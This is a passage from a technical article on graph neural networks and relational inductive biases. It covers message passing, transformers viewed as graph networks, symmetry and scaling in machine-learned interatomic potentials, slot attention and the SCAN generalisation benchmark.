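The spring between A and B has length 1, so it exerts no force. The spring between B and C has length 2, so it pulls B to the right with force +2 and C to the left with force −2. The net forces are 0, +2 and −2, and the new velocities are 0, 0.2 and −0.2. The balls move to 0, 1.02 and 2.98.

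In the fourth step, the forces add up to zero, as Newton's third law requires. If the edge function also returns each spring's stored energy, split between its two edges, the total stored energy is 1. The fifth step gives a kinetic energy of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and the sixth could add the stored and kinetic energy to get 1.04. The real system's energy stays at 1. The small error arises because the stored energy is computed from the positions before the move and the kinetic energy from the velocities after it.

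If we add a fourth ball, D, at rest at 4.5 and join it to C with an identical spring, the new spring has length 1.5 and pulls C and D toward each other with force 1. The net force on C becomes −2 + 1 = −1.

| Ball | Start | Net force, three balls | New position, three balls | Net force, four balls | New position, four balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | +2 | 1.02 | +2 | 1.02 |
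| C | 3 | −2 | 2.98 | −1 | 2.99 |
| D | 4.5 | | | −1 | 4.49 |

With a fourth ball, the functions stay the same, but the program calls the edge function six times instead of four and the node function four times instead of three. A fully connected network with inputs for three balls would have no input for the fourth.

Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) had trained a network of this kind in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*. In their prediction experiments, the training data contained the objects' velocities one time step later but not the forces. The edge function returned 50 numbers for each interaction, and training determined what those numbers stood for. The designers also gave the edge function the difference between the two objects' states instead of their absolute positions, so that shifting the whole scene would change nothing. This invariance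 to shifts is an assumption about physics that sharing functions doesn't provide, and it would be wrong for a scene in which absolute position matters.

Sharing also gets more out of each training example. In a scene where springs join each of four balls to all the others, the edge function is trained on 4 × 3 = 12 interactions, while a fully connected network would get one example from the same scene.

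### Stacking blocks

A block returns a graph, so its output can go straight into another block. The blocks can each have their own weights, like the layers of a convolutional network, or all use the same ones, like the steps of a recurrent network. Repeatedly updating nodes from their neighbours is called message passing.

Information travels one edge per pass. After one pass in the chain, the state of ball A depends only on A and B. If C had started at 2 instead of 3, A would still be at 0. In the second pass, B is at 1.02, so the spring between A and B pulls A with force 0.04, and A moves to 0.0004. This is the first effect of C on A, and D affects A only from the third pass on. In general, after m passes a node's state can depend only on nodes and edges at most m steps away.

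In a simulation this limit can be harmless, since each pass can represent one time step. It matters more for questions about the whole graph, such as finding the shortest route between two distant towns, because a fixed number of passes becomes too few as the map grows. The global attribute offers a shortcut, because one block can collect information from every node and the next can send it back to all of them, but all that information has to fit into one summary of fixed size.

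A common way to arrange blocks is the encode-process-decode design. An encoder block turns the input graph into an internal graph, a core block updates that graph M times, and a decoder block turns the result into the answer. The core uses the same weights on every run, so M can change without adding weights. In the spring example, the encoder might compute the initial forces and energies, the core might advance the system by one time step per run, and the decoder might read off the final positions. Ten runs with time steps of 0.1 would cover one unit of time.

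### What the reuse of functions guarantees

A graph network can run on a graph of any size and shape, which Battaglia and colleagues say automatically supports a form of combinatorial generalisation. In the spring example, the network also gives the right answers for four balls, but only because its hand-written functions contain the correct law. Learned functions may fit every training case and still contain an incorrect law.

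Suppose a network averages the forces on each ball instead of summing them, and trains only on closed rings, where every ball has two springs. A node function that doubles the average is then correct in every training case. On a ball with three springs, the same function gives two thirds of the true force, and the network raises no error. The edge function can fail in a similar way if a larger system stretches a spring further than any spring in training.

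*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) works out when accuracy on small inputs carries over to large ones. The designer must first decide which small and large inputs count as equivalent. A network's outputs then carry over if it treats equivalent inputs alike and if close inputs, whatever their sizes, give close outputs. The right notion of equivalence depends on the task. Adding a spring that exerts no force should leave a ball's motion unchanged, so summing over the springs works but averaging over them doesn't. Duplicating every pixel of a picture should leave its average colour unchanged, so that task calls for a mean instead.

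Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, give conditions under which training on a finite set of small graphs provably suffices for graphs of any size. Their argument requires a measure of distance between graphs and a training set that has an example close to every possible input. It also requires a limit on how quickly the correct answer can change between nearby inputs, and a training penalty that imposes a similar limit on the network's output. Suppose the correct answer and the network's output can each change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every input lies within 0.01 of a training example, and the network's error on the training examples is at most 0.01. The error on any input is then at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05.

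These conditions cover tasks such as finding shortest paths from one node or the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a whole graph. They require much more than shared functions. In experiments with networks that predict how a system changes over time, *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) reports that graph size caused noticeably more error where a few nodes had many more neighbours than the rest.

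### Older designs as special cases

Several architectures from before 2018 turn out to be graph networks with some of the six steps left out. Zaheer and colleagues' Deep Sets processes each node by itself, adds up the results and predicts one answer for the whole set, without using edges. The relation network of Santoro and colleagues does the opposite and skips the node updates. Its formula is

f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ))

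where the sum runs over all pairs of objects. One of their test questions asks whether any rubber thing in a picture is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. For such questions g also receives the question, because it determines which relations matter.

In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) had already described at least eight earlier models as versions of one framework, the message-passing neural network. Its nodes are atoms, its edges are chemical bonds, and it predicts properties of the whole molecule. A message function computes the message from each neighbour, an update function changes each atom's state, and a readout function combines the final states into a prediction. These functions correspond to φᵉ, φᵛ and φᵘ, although the message function doesn't take the global attribute as input and the readout function doesn't take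 the edges.

Describing all eight models in the same way made it easier to spot a flaw in one of them. That model adds up a node's neighbours and its bonds separately, so it can't link a particular neighbour with a particular bond. For example, an atom with a single bond to oxygen and a double bond to nitrogen gets the same totals as one with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen. A message function that takes the neighbour and the bond together can distinguish the two cases.

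The transformer, introduced by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, for translating between languages, belongs to the same family. The table shows which of the six steps each design uses:

| Architecture | Steps it uses | Which entities interact | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 3, 5, 6 | None | One answer per set |
| Relation network | 1, 4, 6 | All pairs | One answer per set |
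| Message-passing network | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | Those that an edge joins | One answer per graph |
| Transformer self-attention | 1, 2, 3 | All pairs, with learned weights | One result per item |

The 2018 paper's 27 authors include the first author from each of the papers on relation networks, message passing and the transformer, so it is not surprising that the framework fits those designs well. The framework can describe almost any computation on pairs, so we can't predict that a design will generalise just because it is a graph network. How it generalises depends on which functions the designer shares across the graph and which edges the graph contains.

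### The transformer as a graph network

Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, goes through the equations one by one. Each word, or more precisely each token (a word or piece of a word), is a node, and there is an edge between every pair. From each node's state the layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update word i, it compares the query of i with the key of every word j, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

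weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

new information for i = Σⱼ (weight of j for i) × valueⱼ

Suppose there are three words, with exponentials of 6, 3 and 1, and their values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the result is 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. Deleting the edge from the third word would leave weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a result of about 13.3. A graph attention network does this by computing the same kind of weights over only the neighbours in a given graph. A transformer gets no such graph, but it can learn to give a word a weight so close to zero that the word barely affects the result.

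A transformer layer usually computes several sets of weights, called heads, in parallel. Battaglia and colleagues interpret the heads as different types of edges. One head might represent grammatical links and another links of meaning. The weights in each head add up to 1, so attention computes a weighted average. Averaging alone would give the same result for two equal pulls in the same direction as for one, whereas the spring network adds them.

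Without information about word positions, self-attention between all pairs of words would treat a sentence as a set, and "John saw Mary" would contain the same nodes as "Mary saw John". Transformers therefore add each word's position to its state. Joshi calls this a hint about the structure of the input, which the network can use or ignore, while a recurrent layer fixes the order by design. Language models that predict the next word also remove some edges, using a mask that prevents later words from affecting earlier ones (*An Introduction to Transformers*, 2023). A text of 1,000 words then has 500,500 possible edges instead of a million, counting each word's edge to itself.

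The transformer makes it harder to say who was right about built-in structure. Its design doesn't specify which entities are related, in line with Sutton's advice to leave such things to learning. But it does build in separate items, pairwise interactions, and the same functions for all of them. A fully connected graph with one shared function is very different from a fully connected layer, where each connection has its own weight. The success of transformers is thus compatible with the weaker half of the 2018 proposal, that shared rules for entities and pairs are useful, but it counts against the need to specify the relations by hand.

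Joshi gives another reason for that success, which has little to do with generalisation. Transformers use large, regular matrix multiplications, which current chips perform very quickly. Most graph networks have to look up each node's neighbours and gather their messages, which makes them orders of magnitude slower to train at typical sizes. Joshi also cites evidence that transformers can learn some biases of graph networks, such as giving more weight to nearby items, when they train on enough data. So even when data is scarce, the benefit of a built-in graph has to outweigh the slower training.

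The designer still has to choose the nodes. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) argues that a transformer can discover the graph for itself, which reduces graph design to choosing suitable tokens. When the graph is already known, encoding it in tokens can take a lot of computation. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) notes that a transformer's connections don't contain the structure of the input graph, so the tokens must encode it. With one token per directed edge, a graph of 100 nodes in which every node links to every other needs 9,900 tokens, and self-attention then compares about 98 million pairs.

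Battaglia and colleagues listed how to choose nodes as an open question, since no method could reliably pick out separate objects in raw images. They also asked how a graph could change during a computation, for example when an object breaks and one node should become several.

### Limits that the authors conceded

Message passing can't tell some different graphs apart, a limitation noted in the 2018 paper. For example, six identical balls can be joined by identical springs into either one ring of six or two separate rings of three. If the nodes have no positions or other distinguishing attributes, every ball in both graphs has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours in turn, and so on. All twelve balls therefore receive the same messages in every pass, whatever the weights. Summing the node values at the end doesn't help, because each graph has six nodes with the same value.

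*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) makes this limit exact by comparing message passing with the Weisfeiler–Leman test, an older procedure for checking whether two graphs have the same structure. The test starts by colouring each node according to its attributes. It then repeatedly recolours each node based on its current colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If the two graphs' colours ever differ, the graphs have different structures. The paper proves that whenever a message-passing network distinguishes two graphs, this test does too. In the six-ball example, all the nodes start with the same colour and still match after every round.

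Many networks fall short of this limit because their aggregation function discards information. If one node has neighbours with values 1 and 3, and another has neighbours with values 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2 and the maximum is 3 for both, but the sums are 4 and 8. A plain sum can also fail, since 1 and 3 have the same total as 2 and 2. But Xu and colleagues prove that, for inputs from a countable range and a limited number of neighbours, some function applied to each neighbour before the addition gives each distinct collection of values a different total. The best aggregation function still depends on the task, because a network that reaches the limit may retain differences that don't matter.

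Researchers have since found several ways past the limit. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes tests that colour pairs or larger groups of nodes, networks that process many subgraphs of one graph, and networks that give nodes random or positional labels. With random labels, a ball in a ring of three can receive its own label back after three passes, which can't happen in a ring of six. Larger groups require more computation, however, and with random labels the answer for the same graph can vary from one run to the next. Battaglia and colleagues mention a proposal to replace strict invariance to order with states that change predictably when the order changes, so the network can retain more of the structure.

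They also concede that recursion (a procedure that calls itself), control flow and repetition until some condition holds are not straightforward to express as nodes and edges. In depth-first search, for example, a program follows one path through a graph until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last junction and tries the next path. It has to remember every junction it must still return to, and the number of junctions can grow with the graph, but each node's state has a fixed size. Message passing doesn't supply the memory this requires, so *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, 2023) added a stack, a component from conventional computing that returns the most recently stored item first. Together with training on intermediate steps that better matched the recursion, the stack significantly improved depth-first search on graphs larger than those in training.

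## Tests of architectures with built-in relations

Researchers usually test what a graph network's functions have learned by training the network on systems of one size, testing it on systems of another, and comparing its errors with those of a less structured network. In early tests, graph networks did much better. Larger datasets have since made much stronger competitors possible.

### From six bodies to twelve

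Interaction networks were the 2018 position paper's first example of graph networks generalising to new combinations. Battaglia and colleagues trained them in 2016 on three simulated worlds: bodies that attract each other by gravity, balls that bounce around a box, and a string of masses joined by springs that falls towards a fixed disc. Each world supplied a million training examples, each covering a one-millisecond step. Every training scene had six bodies, six balls or 15 masses, depending on the world.

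On new scenes with six bodies, the interaction network's mean squared error was 0.25. A fully connected network that received the whole scene as one list had an error of 79, barely better than the 82 from assuming constant velocities. Its input included which objects were related, but it would have had to learn how to use this information. Removing the interaction network's edge function raised its error to 76, so nearly all its accuracy came from computing interactions. The fully connected network was a weak baseline, with two layers of 300 units, and few better ones were available in 2016. The comparison shows that sharing one function across pairs greatly reduces error, but not whether graph networks are better than other designs that also share functions.

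The next table compares errors on scenes of other sizes for a network trained on the original size and one trained on the test size.

| Test scene | Predicting no change | Trained on the test size | Trained on the original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bodies | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| 12 bodies | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 balls | 0.054 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0019 | 0.004 |
| String of 5 masses | 0.0080 | 0.0030 | 0.00052 |
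| String of 30 masses | 0.010 | 0.00066 | 0.00074 |

The transferred network's error on 12 bodies was about 31 times its error on six, mostly because the task is harder. Even a network trained on 12 bodies had an error of 5.2, and the transferred network's error was about 50% higher than that. With three bodies, the transferred network did four times better than the one trained on three. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that it benefited from more experience of interactions, since a scene with six bodies contains 30 of them and a scene with three contains six.

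The network also ran for thousands of steps, using each prediction as the input to the next. Videos of these runs usually looked the same as videos from the physics engine, but the positions didn't always match, because gravity and collisions magnify tiny errors until the bodies end up in quite different places. Long runs are therefore stronger evidence that the network has learned plausible physics than that it can forecast a particular system.

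The designers gave the network each object's exact position, velocity and mass, and told it which masses were joined by springs. In the other two worlds, the graph connected every object to every other, so the edges gave it no information, and its success came from having the right entities and a shared rule. A ball was in a collision on fewer than 1% of the time steps, and the network had to learn that the relation between two balls matters only when they touch.

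Doubling the number of bodies tests productivity, because the masses and starting distances stayed within the trained ranges. One of the string experiments comes closer to recombining parts in a new arrangement. The network was trained on strings with exactly one end fixed in place. When neither end was fixed, its error was 0.0014, compared with 0.0010 for a network trained on such strings. With both ends fixed, the two networks had the same error, 0.00097.

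### Robots, formulas and grids

Most of the other evidence from 2018 also concerns transfer to new sizes. Battaglia and colleagues cite work by Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and others in which graph networks learned to predict the movements of simulated robots and then also worked on robots with a different number of joints. They list similar results for planning problems, choosing actions in scenes with new numbers of objects, and optimisation problems of very different sizes.

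Their most demanding example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

is satisfiable, for instance with a true, b false and c true. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses doesn't change the answer. A graph with nodes for variables and clauses builds in this indifference, whereas a network that reads the formula as text has to learn it. Daniel Selsam and colleagues found that their graph network still performed well on problems of other sizes. It also retained good performance when they strongly changed the kind of formula, including the typical local structure of its graph. This second change matters more, because a network can pass a size test by relying on local patterns that all the training graphs share.

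Later work on robots weakened the case for supplying the graph. NerveNet, from 2018, represented each movable part of a snake-like or centipede-like robot as a node. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) reports that NerveNet outperformed fully connected networks both on the robots it trained on and on altered ones, such as robots of a different size or with a disability. It also reports that Amorpheus, a transformer that ignores how the robot's parts are joined, later outperformed NerveNet. This result counts against specifying the edges by hand, but not against shared functions, which a transformer also has.

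Jiang and colleagues found that relations written by a designer benefited agents learning small grid games by trial and error. Each cell of the grid was a node, and written rules determined the edges. Eight rules linked each cell to its direct neighbours. With these rules alone, the network is equivalent to a 3 × 3 convolution. Other rules linked distant cells. For example, "left" links cell a to cell b whenever a's horizontal coordinate is smaller than b's. A 3 × 3 convolution needs N layers to carry information across N cells, while a "left" edge carries it in one layer.

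In one game, agents had to reach a goal without falling into rivers of lava. They trained on maps with two rivers and were tested on maps with one or three. Across their tasks, Jiang and colleagues report that their network generalised better than convolutional networks and Neural Logic Machines, a design based on first-order logic, both under training conditions and beyond them. In another game, the facts about which weapon defeats which monster changed in every episode. The network received these facts as a second graph, and the designers linked each object on the map to its entry in that graph by hand. These experiments are good evidence that relations help when someone knows which ones matter, but an agent that had to find the relevant relations by itself would face a harder problem.

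### Atoms as a testing ground

Chemistry offers the best test of whether built-in structure still helps when data is plentiful. Chemists can compute the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom with density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method, but the calculation is slow. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that predicts the same energies and forces much faster from the elements and positions of the atoms. It models atoms in the way an interaction network models planets. Most designs are graph networks that put an edge between any two atoms closer than a cutoff distance. The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) dataset now provides about 100 million examples.

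These problems have known symmetries. If someone rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A force of (1, 0) on an atom has to become (0, 1) after a quarter turn. A network f is equivariant if its design guarantees this:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where x is the input and g is a rotation or another transformation. Rotational symmetry counts as a relational inductive bias in the sense of the 2018 paper, because it constrains how entities interact. For example, it prevents the energy of a pair of atoms from depending on the direction in which the pair happens to point.

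A network without this guarantee can learn the symmetry from transformed copies of its training examples, a technique called data augmentation. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many copies each symmetry would require. They assume that energies change noticeably over about 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the atoms that matter lie within 4 ångströms. A sphere of this radius has a surface area of 4π × 4² ≈ 200 square ångströms, and dividing it into patches of 0.1 × 0.1 ångström gives about 20,000 orientations.

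| Change to the input | Copies needed per example |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1 million |
| Reordering of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |

The estimate explains why almost every modern design builds in invariance to the order of the atoms and to shifts of the whole system, while several recent ones learn to handle rotations from data. Large datasets make rotations even easier to learn, because they contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

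### Does the advantage survive more data and computing power?

If Sutton is right, the benefit of built-in structure should fade as datasets and computers grow. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* with two transformers, one standard and one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. The task was to predict how three to ten rigid objects would move and collide, given their shapes and positions at two moments. The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With practically unlimited data, the lowest loss for a budget of C operations was about

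1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer

0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one

By these formulas, the standard transformer's loss is 2.3 times that of the equivariant one at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 times at 10¹⁹. Brehmer and colleagues summarise the advantage as roughly a factor of two at every compute budget. The confidence intervals for the exponents overlap, so the data fit a constant advantage as well as they fit the shrinking one in the formulas, under which the two curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations.

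When there were few distinct training examples, however, the standard transformer performed far worse than the equivariant model if it was trained without augmentation. With augmentation and thousands of passes through the data, it became as data-efficient as the equivariant model. In this experiment, the designers could therefore build their knowledge of the symmetry into the training examples instead of the network.

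Brehmer and colleagues measured the advantage in computation by counting theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in actual training time. They also report that the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead.

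In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the benefit of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four types of graph network on up to 34 million molecules from OMol25, using each molecule once. The least constrained type processed the relative positions of atoms directly, and the other three built in rotational symmetry in increasingly rich forms. The loss fell as a power of the computing budget for all four, with exponents of 0.142, 0.173, 0.255 and 0.403. Ten times as much computation therefore cut the loss by 28% for the least constrained type and by 60% for the richest, called eSEN. When data limited performance, ten times as much data cut the loss by 51% for the least constrained type and by 82% for eSEN.

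Augmentation didn't close this gap. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, and eSEN's lead over the unconstrained network kept growing even when that network was trained on transformed copies. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't help either. It required six times as many operations per example and left the exponent for computation unchanged.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of built-in symmetry, but the unconstrained network was a plain one. Its accuracy got worse with more layers, whereas the equivariant networks improved up to at least 12 layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh couldn't train ordinary transformers stably on the task, and they limited every model to what fits on one 40-gigabyte graphics processor. The four types also differ in more than symmetry. One comparison avoids this problem because it stays within eSEN, where representing directions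 in finer detail also improved the exponent.

A stronger unconstrained network produced the opposite ranking. Bigi and colleagues used PET, a graph network that runs a small transformer over each atom's neighbourhood and has no built-in rotational symmetry. On SPICE, a molecular dataset, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. For molecules from the PubChem database, its energy error was 0.09 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, against 0.15 for eSEN. PET's force errors were higher than eSEN's in water (3.05 against 2.50 meV per ångström) and in amino acids surrounded by water. PET also trained for three times as many passes as eSEN, although Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was similar because each pass required less.

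A larger version of PET, with 730 million parameters, matched the best equivariant models at identifying stable materials. It scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, on a measure that penalises both missed materials and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The developers averaged its predictions over many rotations at test time, which restored some of the symmetry, but this made a significant difference on only one of the measures.

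Learned symmetry is only approximate, which matters for one crystal structure of titanium that is perfectly symmetric but unstable. An equivariant network predicts exactly zero force there, so a program looking for the nearest stable structure never leaves it. PET's small errors push the atoms out of the symmetric arrangement, and they settle into a different structure. This can be useful for finding stable materials, but it is a nuisance for a researcher who wants to study the symmetric structure. Bigi and colleagues recover that structure by removing the part of each force that would break the symmetry.

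Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) also removed the graph in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They trained an almost unmodified language-model transformer with a billion parameters on the atoms' coordinates, with no cutoff distance and no built-in rotational symmetry. They compared it with a six-million-parameter version of eSEN, which uses each parameter many more times. Both models trained on the same four million molecules with similar amounts of computation.

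| Measure | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 117.99 | 129.77 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 18.35 | 13.01 |
| Time for 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer's energy error is 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error is 41% higher. As Bigi and colleagues note, most applications rely mainly or entirely on forces, so for practical purposes eSEN is more accurate, though the transformer is faster. The test molecules contained elements that occurred in training, but in chemical compositions that didn't, so the comparison tests recombination as well as accuracy.

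The transformer also learned much of what designers usually build in. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance and dropped off at about 6 to 12 ångströms, the range of the cutoffs that designers choose by hand. In later layers, attention reached further, especially for atoms with few close neighbours, an adjustment that a fixed cutoff can't make. When Kreiman and colleagues compared the forces predicted for a rotated molecule with the rotated forces for the original, the directions agreed almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. The phrase "without physical priors" is a little too strong, though, because the training data included rotated copies.

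Kreiman and colleagues even tested whether the transformer could learn that the order of the atoms doesn't matter. They numbered the atoms, so the network could treat the same molecule differently when the order changed. After training, shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, under 5% of the model's error. The network evidently generalised from a tiny share of the possible orderings. Bigi and colleagues' estimate implies that this is infeasible, since no dataset contains all 30! orderings of 30 atoms, but it assumes that the network has to see every ordering. Kreiman and colleagues don't recommend learning this symmetry in practice, because it is so easy to build in.

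### Which parts of the structure keep helping

Comparing whole architectures makes it hard to tell which ingredient is responsible for a difference. Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, removed ingredients one at a time from a single design and repeated the experiment with 4 million and 102 million training examples. Their network always computes attention within each atom's neighbourhood. It can add attention between all pairs of atoms, however far apart, and extra codes for distances and angles. These are the errors of the version with 85 million parameters, in meV per atom for energy and meV per ångström for forces:

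| Ingredients | Energy, 4 million | Energy, 102 million | Force, 4 million | Force, 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods only | 1.72 | 0.96 | 8.48 | 6.15 |
| With all-pairs attention | 1.25 | 0.64 | 7.55 | 5.23 |
| With all-pairs attention and geometric codes | 1.16 | 0.67 | 6.88 | 5.10 |

With 4 million examples, leaving out the geometric codes raised the force error by 10%. With 102 million, leaving them out raised the force error by less than 3% and slightly reduced the energy error. The network also ran more than three times as fast without them. When all-pairs attention was left out as well, the energy error rose by 38% on the small dataset and by 50% on the large one.

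The results for the geometric codes fit the prediction in Sutton's essay well. The codes contain specific knowledge that the network can learn for itself if it is large enough and has enough examples. A version with 35 million parameters still benefited from the codes on the large dataset. The comparison between the two datasets is imperfect, because the network also processed about three times as many examples in total when training on the larger dataset.

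All-pairs attention gives a lasting gain here for a different reason: it loosens a relational bias that doesn't fit the problem. A graph with a cutoff leaves out direct effects between distant atoms, but electric charges act over long distances. This omission does the most harm in large molecules. For large biological molecules, adding all-pairs attention to the neighbourhoods reduced the energy error on the large dataset from 0.40 to 0.15.

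A cutoff can also make a network perform poorly when the graph's structure changes. Kreiman and colleagues cite earlier work by two of their own team, which found that graph networks for molecules tend to overfit to the graph structures in their training data and perform poorly on new molecular geometries. If atoms move closer together, more of them fall within the cutoff, and each node receives more messages than it did in training. A spring network trained only on balls with two springs has the same weakness.

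Qu and colleagues' model still guarantees by design that shifting the whole system or reordering the atoms makes no difference, that the total energy is a sum over atoms, and that the forces conserve energy. It has to learn how to handle rotations and long-range effects. The researchers never removed the neighbourhood attention, so their experiment can't show whether that part has become unnecessary too.

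The results for and against building in rotational symmetry conflict less than they seem to. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared eSEN with a plain network that trained on each molecule once, while Bigi and colleagues compared it with a large transformer-based network that had extra training passes to learn the symmetry. The scaling exponent of a weak unconstrained design may not apply to a strong one. On present evidence, a designer can leave out rotational symmetry without losing accuracy, given enough data and a good architecture. It is unclear which choice needs less compute at the largest scales.

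Both sides of this dispute use models with separate entities and shared functions. Even the standard transformer of Brehmer and colleagues used information about which surface pieces belonged to which object. Half of its attention heads were restricted to pieces of the same object, and the program forced all the pieces of an object to move together, which improved the predictions substantially. The experiments on molecules support Sutton on some symmetries, but they do not test his advice against building in objects, because the dataset already lists the atoms.

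### Getting entities from raw images

A photograph doesn't come with a list of its objects. In 2018, Battaglia and colleagues discussed getting around this by treating every region of an image as a node and connecting all the nodes. They pointed out that these regions may not correspond to objects, and that the true graph usually has far fewer edges. The molecular transformer suggests that a network can learn which edges matter once it has the right nodes, but finding those nodes is a separate problem.

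Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the best-known attempt to learn them. A slot is a vector that is meant to end up describing one object. The method works as follows:

1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of patches, each with a vector that describes its content and position.
2. The program creates a fixed number of slots, such as seven, and gives each a random starting vector from the same distribution.
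3. It compares every slot with every patch. For each patch, it converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 across the slots.
4. Each slot takes the weighted average of the patches, using its own weights.
5. A small recurrent network updates each slot from its old vector and this average. The program then repeats steps 3 to 5, typically three times in all.
6. A decoder turns each slot into a partial picture and a mask that marks where it applies, and combines them into one image.

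Training reduces the difference between this image and the original, so nobody has to label the objects.

The third step makes the slots compete. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 across the inputs, and several slots could all concentrate on the same patch. In slot attention, a patch that gives 0.9 of its weight to one slot has only 0.1 left for the others. Suppose there are two slots and three patches, and a single number, redness, describes each patch. The patches have redness 10, 8 and 1. Slot A starts with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which leaves 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for slot B. The averages are

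A: (9 + 6.4 + 0.1) / 1.8 ≈ 8.6

B: (1 + 1.6 + 0.9) / 1.2 ≈ 2.9

Slot A now resembles the two red patches, and slot B is closer to the third. In the next round, each slot usually gets a larger share of the patches it resembles, so the division becomes sharper.

All slots share the same functions and starting distribution, so they are interchangeable, like the nodes of a graph network. At test time, the program can use more slots than in training, and so process scenes with more objects. The slots can then serve as nodes in a graph network or items in a transformer.

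However, this procedure does not define what an object is. The network groups patches in whatever way makes the picture easiest to reconstruct. In a simple scene of evenly coloured shapes, this tends to produce one slot per shape. In a photograph, a striped shirt may be easier to reconstruct from several slots, while a grey cat and the grey sofa it sits on may be easier to reconstruct from a single slot. An alternative is to take the patch vectors or object outlines from a vision model already trained on many images, in which case the knowledge of objects comes mostly from data and the slots only organise it.

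The right division into entities also depends on the task. A car is one entity to someone crossing the road and thousands to a mechanic, but the reconstruction error is the same for both tasks. In a physics simulator, the programmer has already chosen the entities, so good results on planets, springs and atoms don't show how well a network would do if it had to choose them itself.

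## Controlled experiments on unseen combinations

Sentences are already divided into words, so a network that reads them doesn't have to find its own entities. This makes language convenient for testing recombination in isolation. Most of the experiments use small artificial languages, in which a program can generate every sentence with its correct answer and the experimenter can choose exactly which combinations to withhold from training.

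### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, the best known of these languages. A network reads a command in simplified English and writes the actions that carry it out:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. The language has 102 phrases without a conjunction. Either "and" or "after" can join any two of them, which gives 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks. The table shows the best average accuracy on each test.

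| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, plus the commands for other actions | "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, plus the commands for other actions | "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

On the random test, a network trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, still got about 93% of the rest right. Errors on the length test came partly from ending answers at the wrong point. Forcing the best network to write answers of the correct length raised its accuracy from 20.8% to 60.2%.

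"Turn left" and "jump" gave very different results because the action LTURN appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only in the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal representations of different commands, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, but the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. Even the success with "turn left" was odd, as one network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed on "jump right and turn left".

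A learner that has seen "jump" only on its own arguably has no reason to think that the word combines like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them the network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network improved gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule would reach nearly 100% after a few examples.

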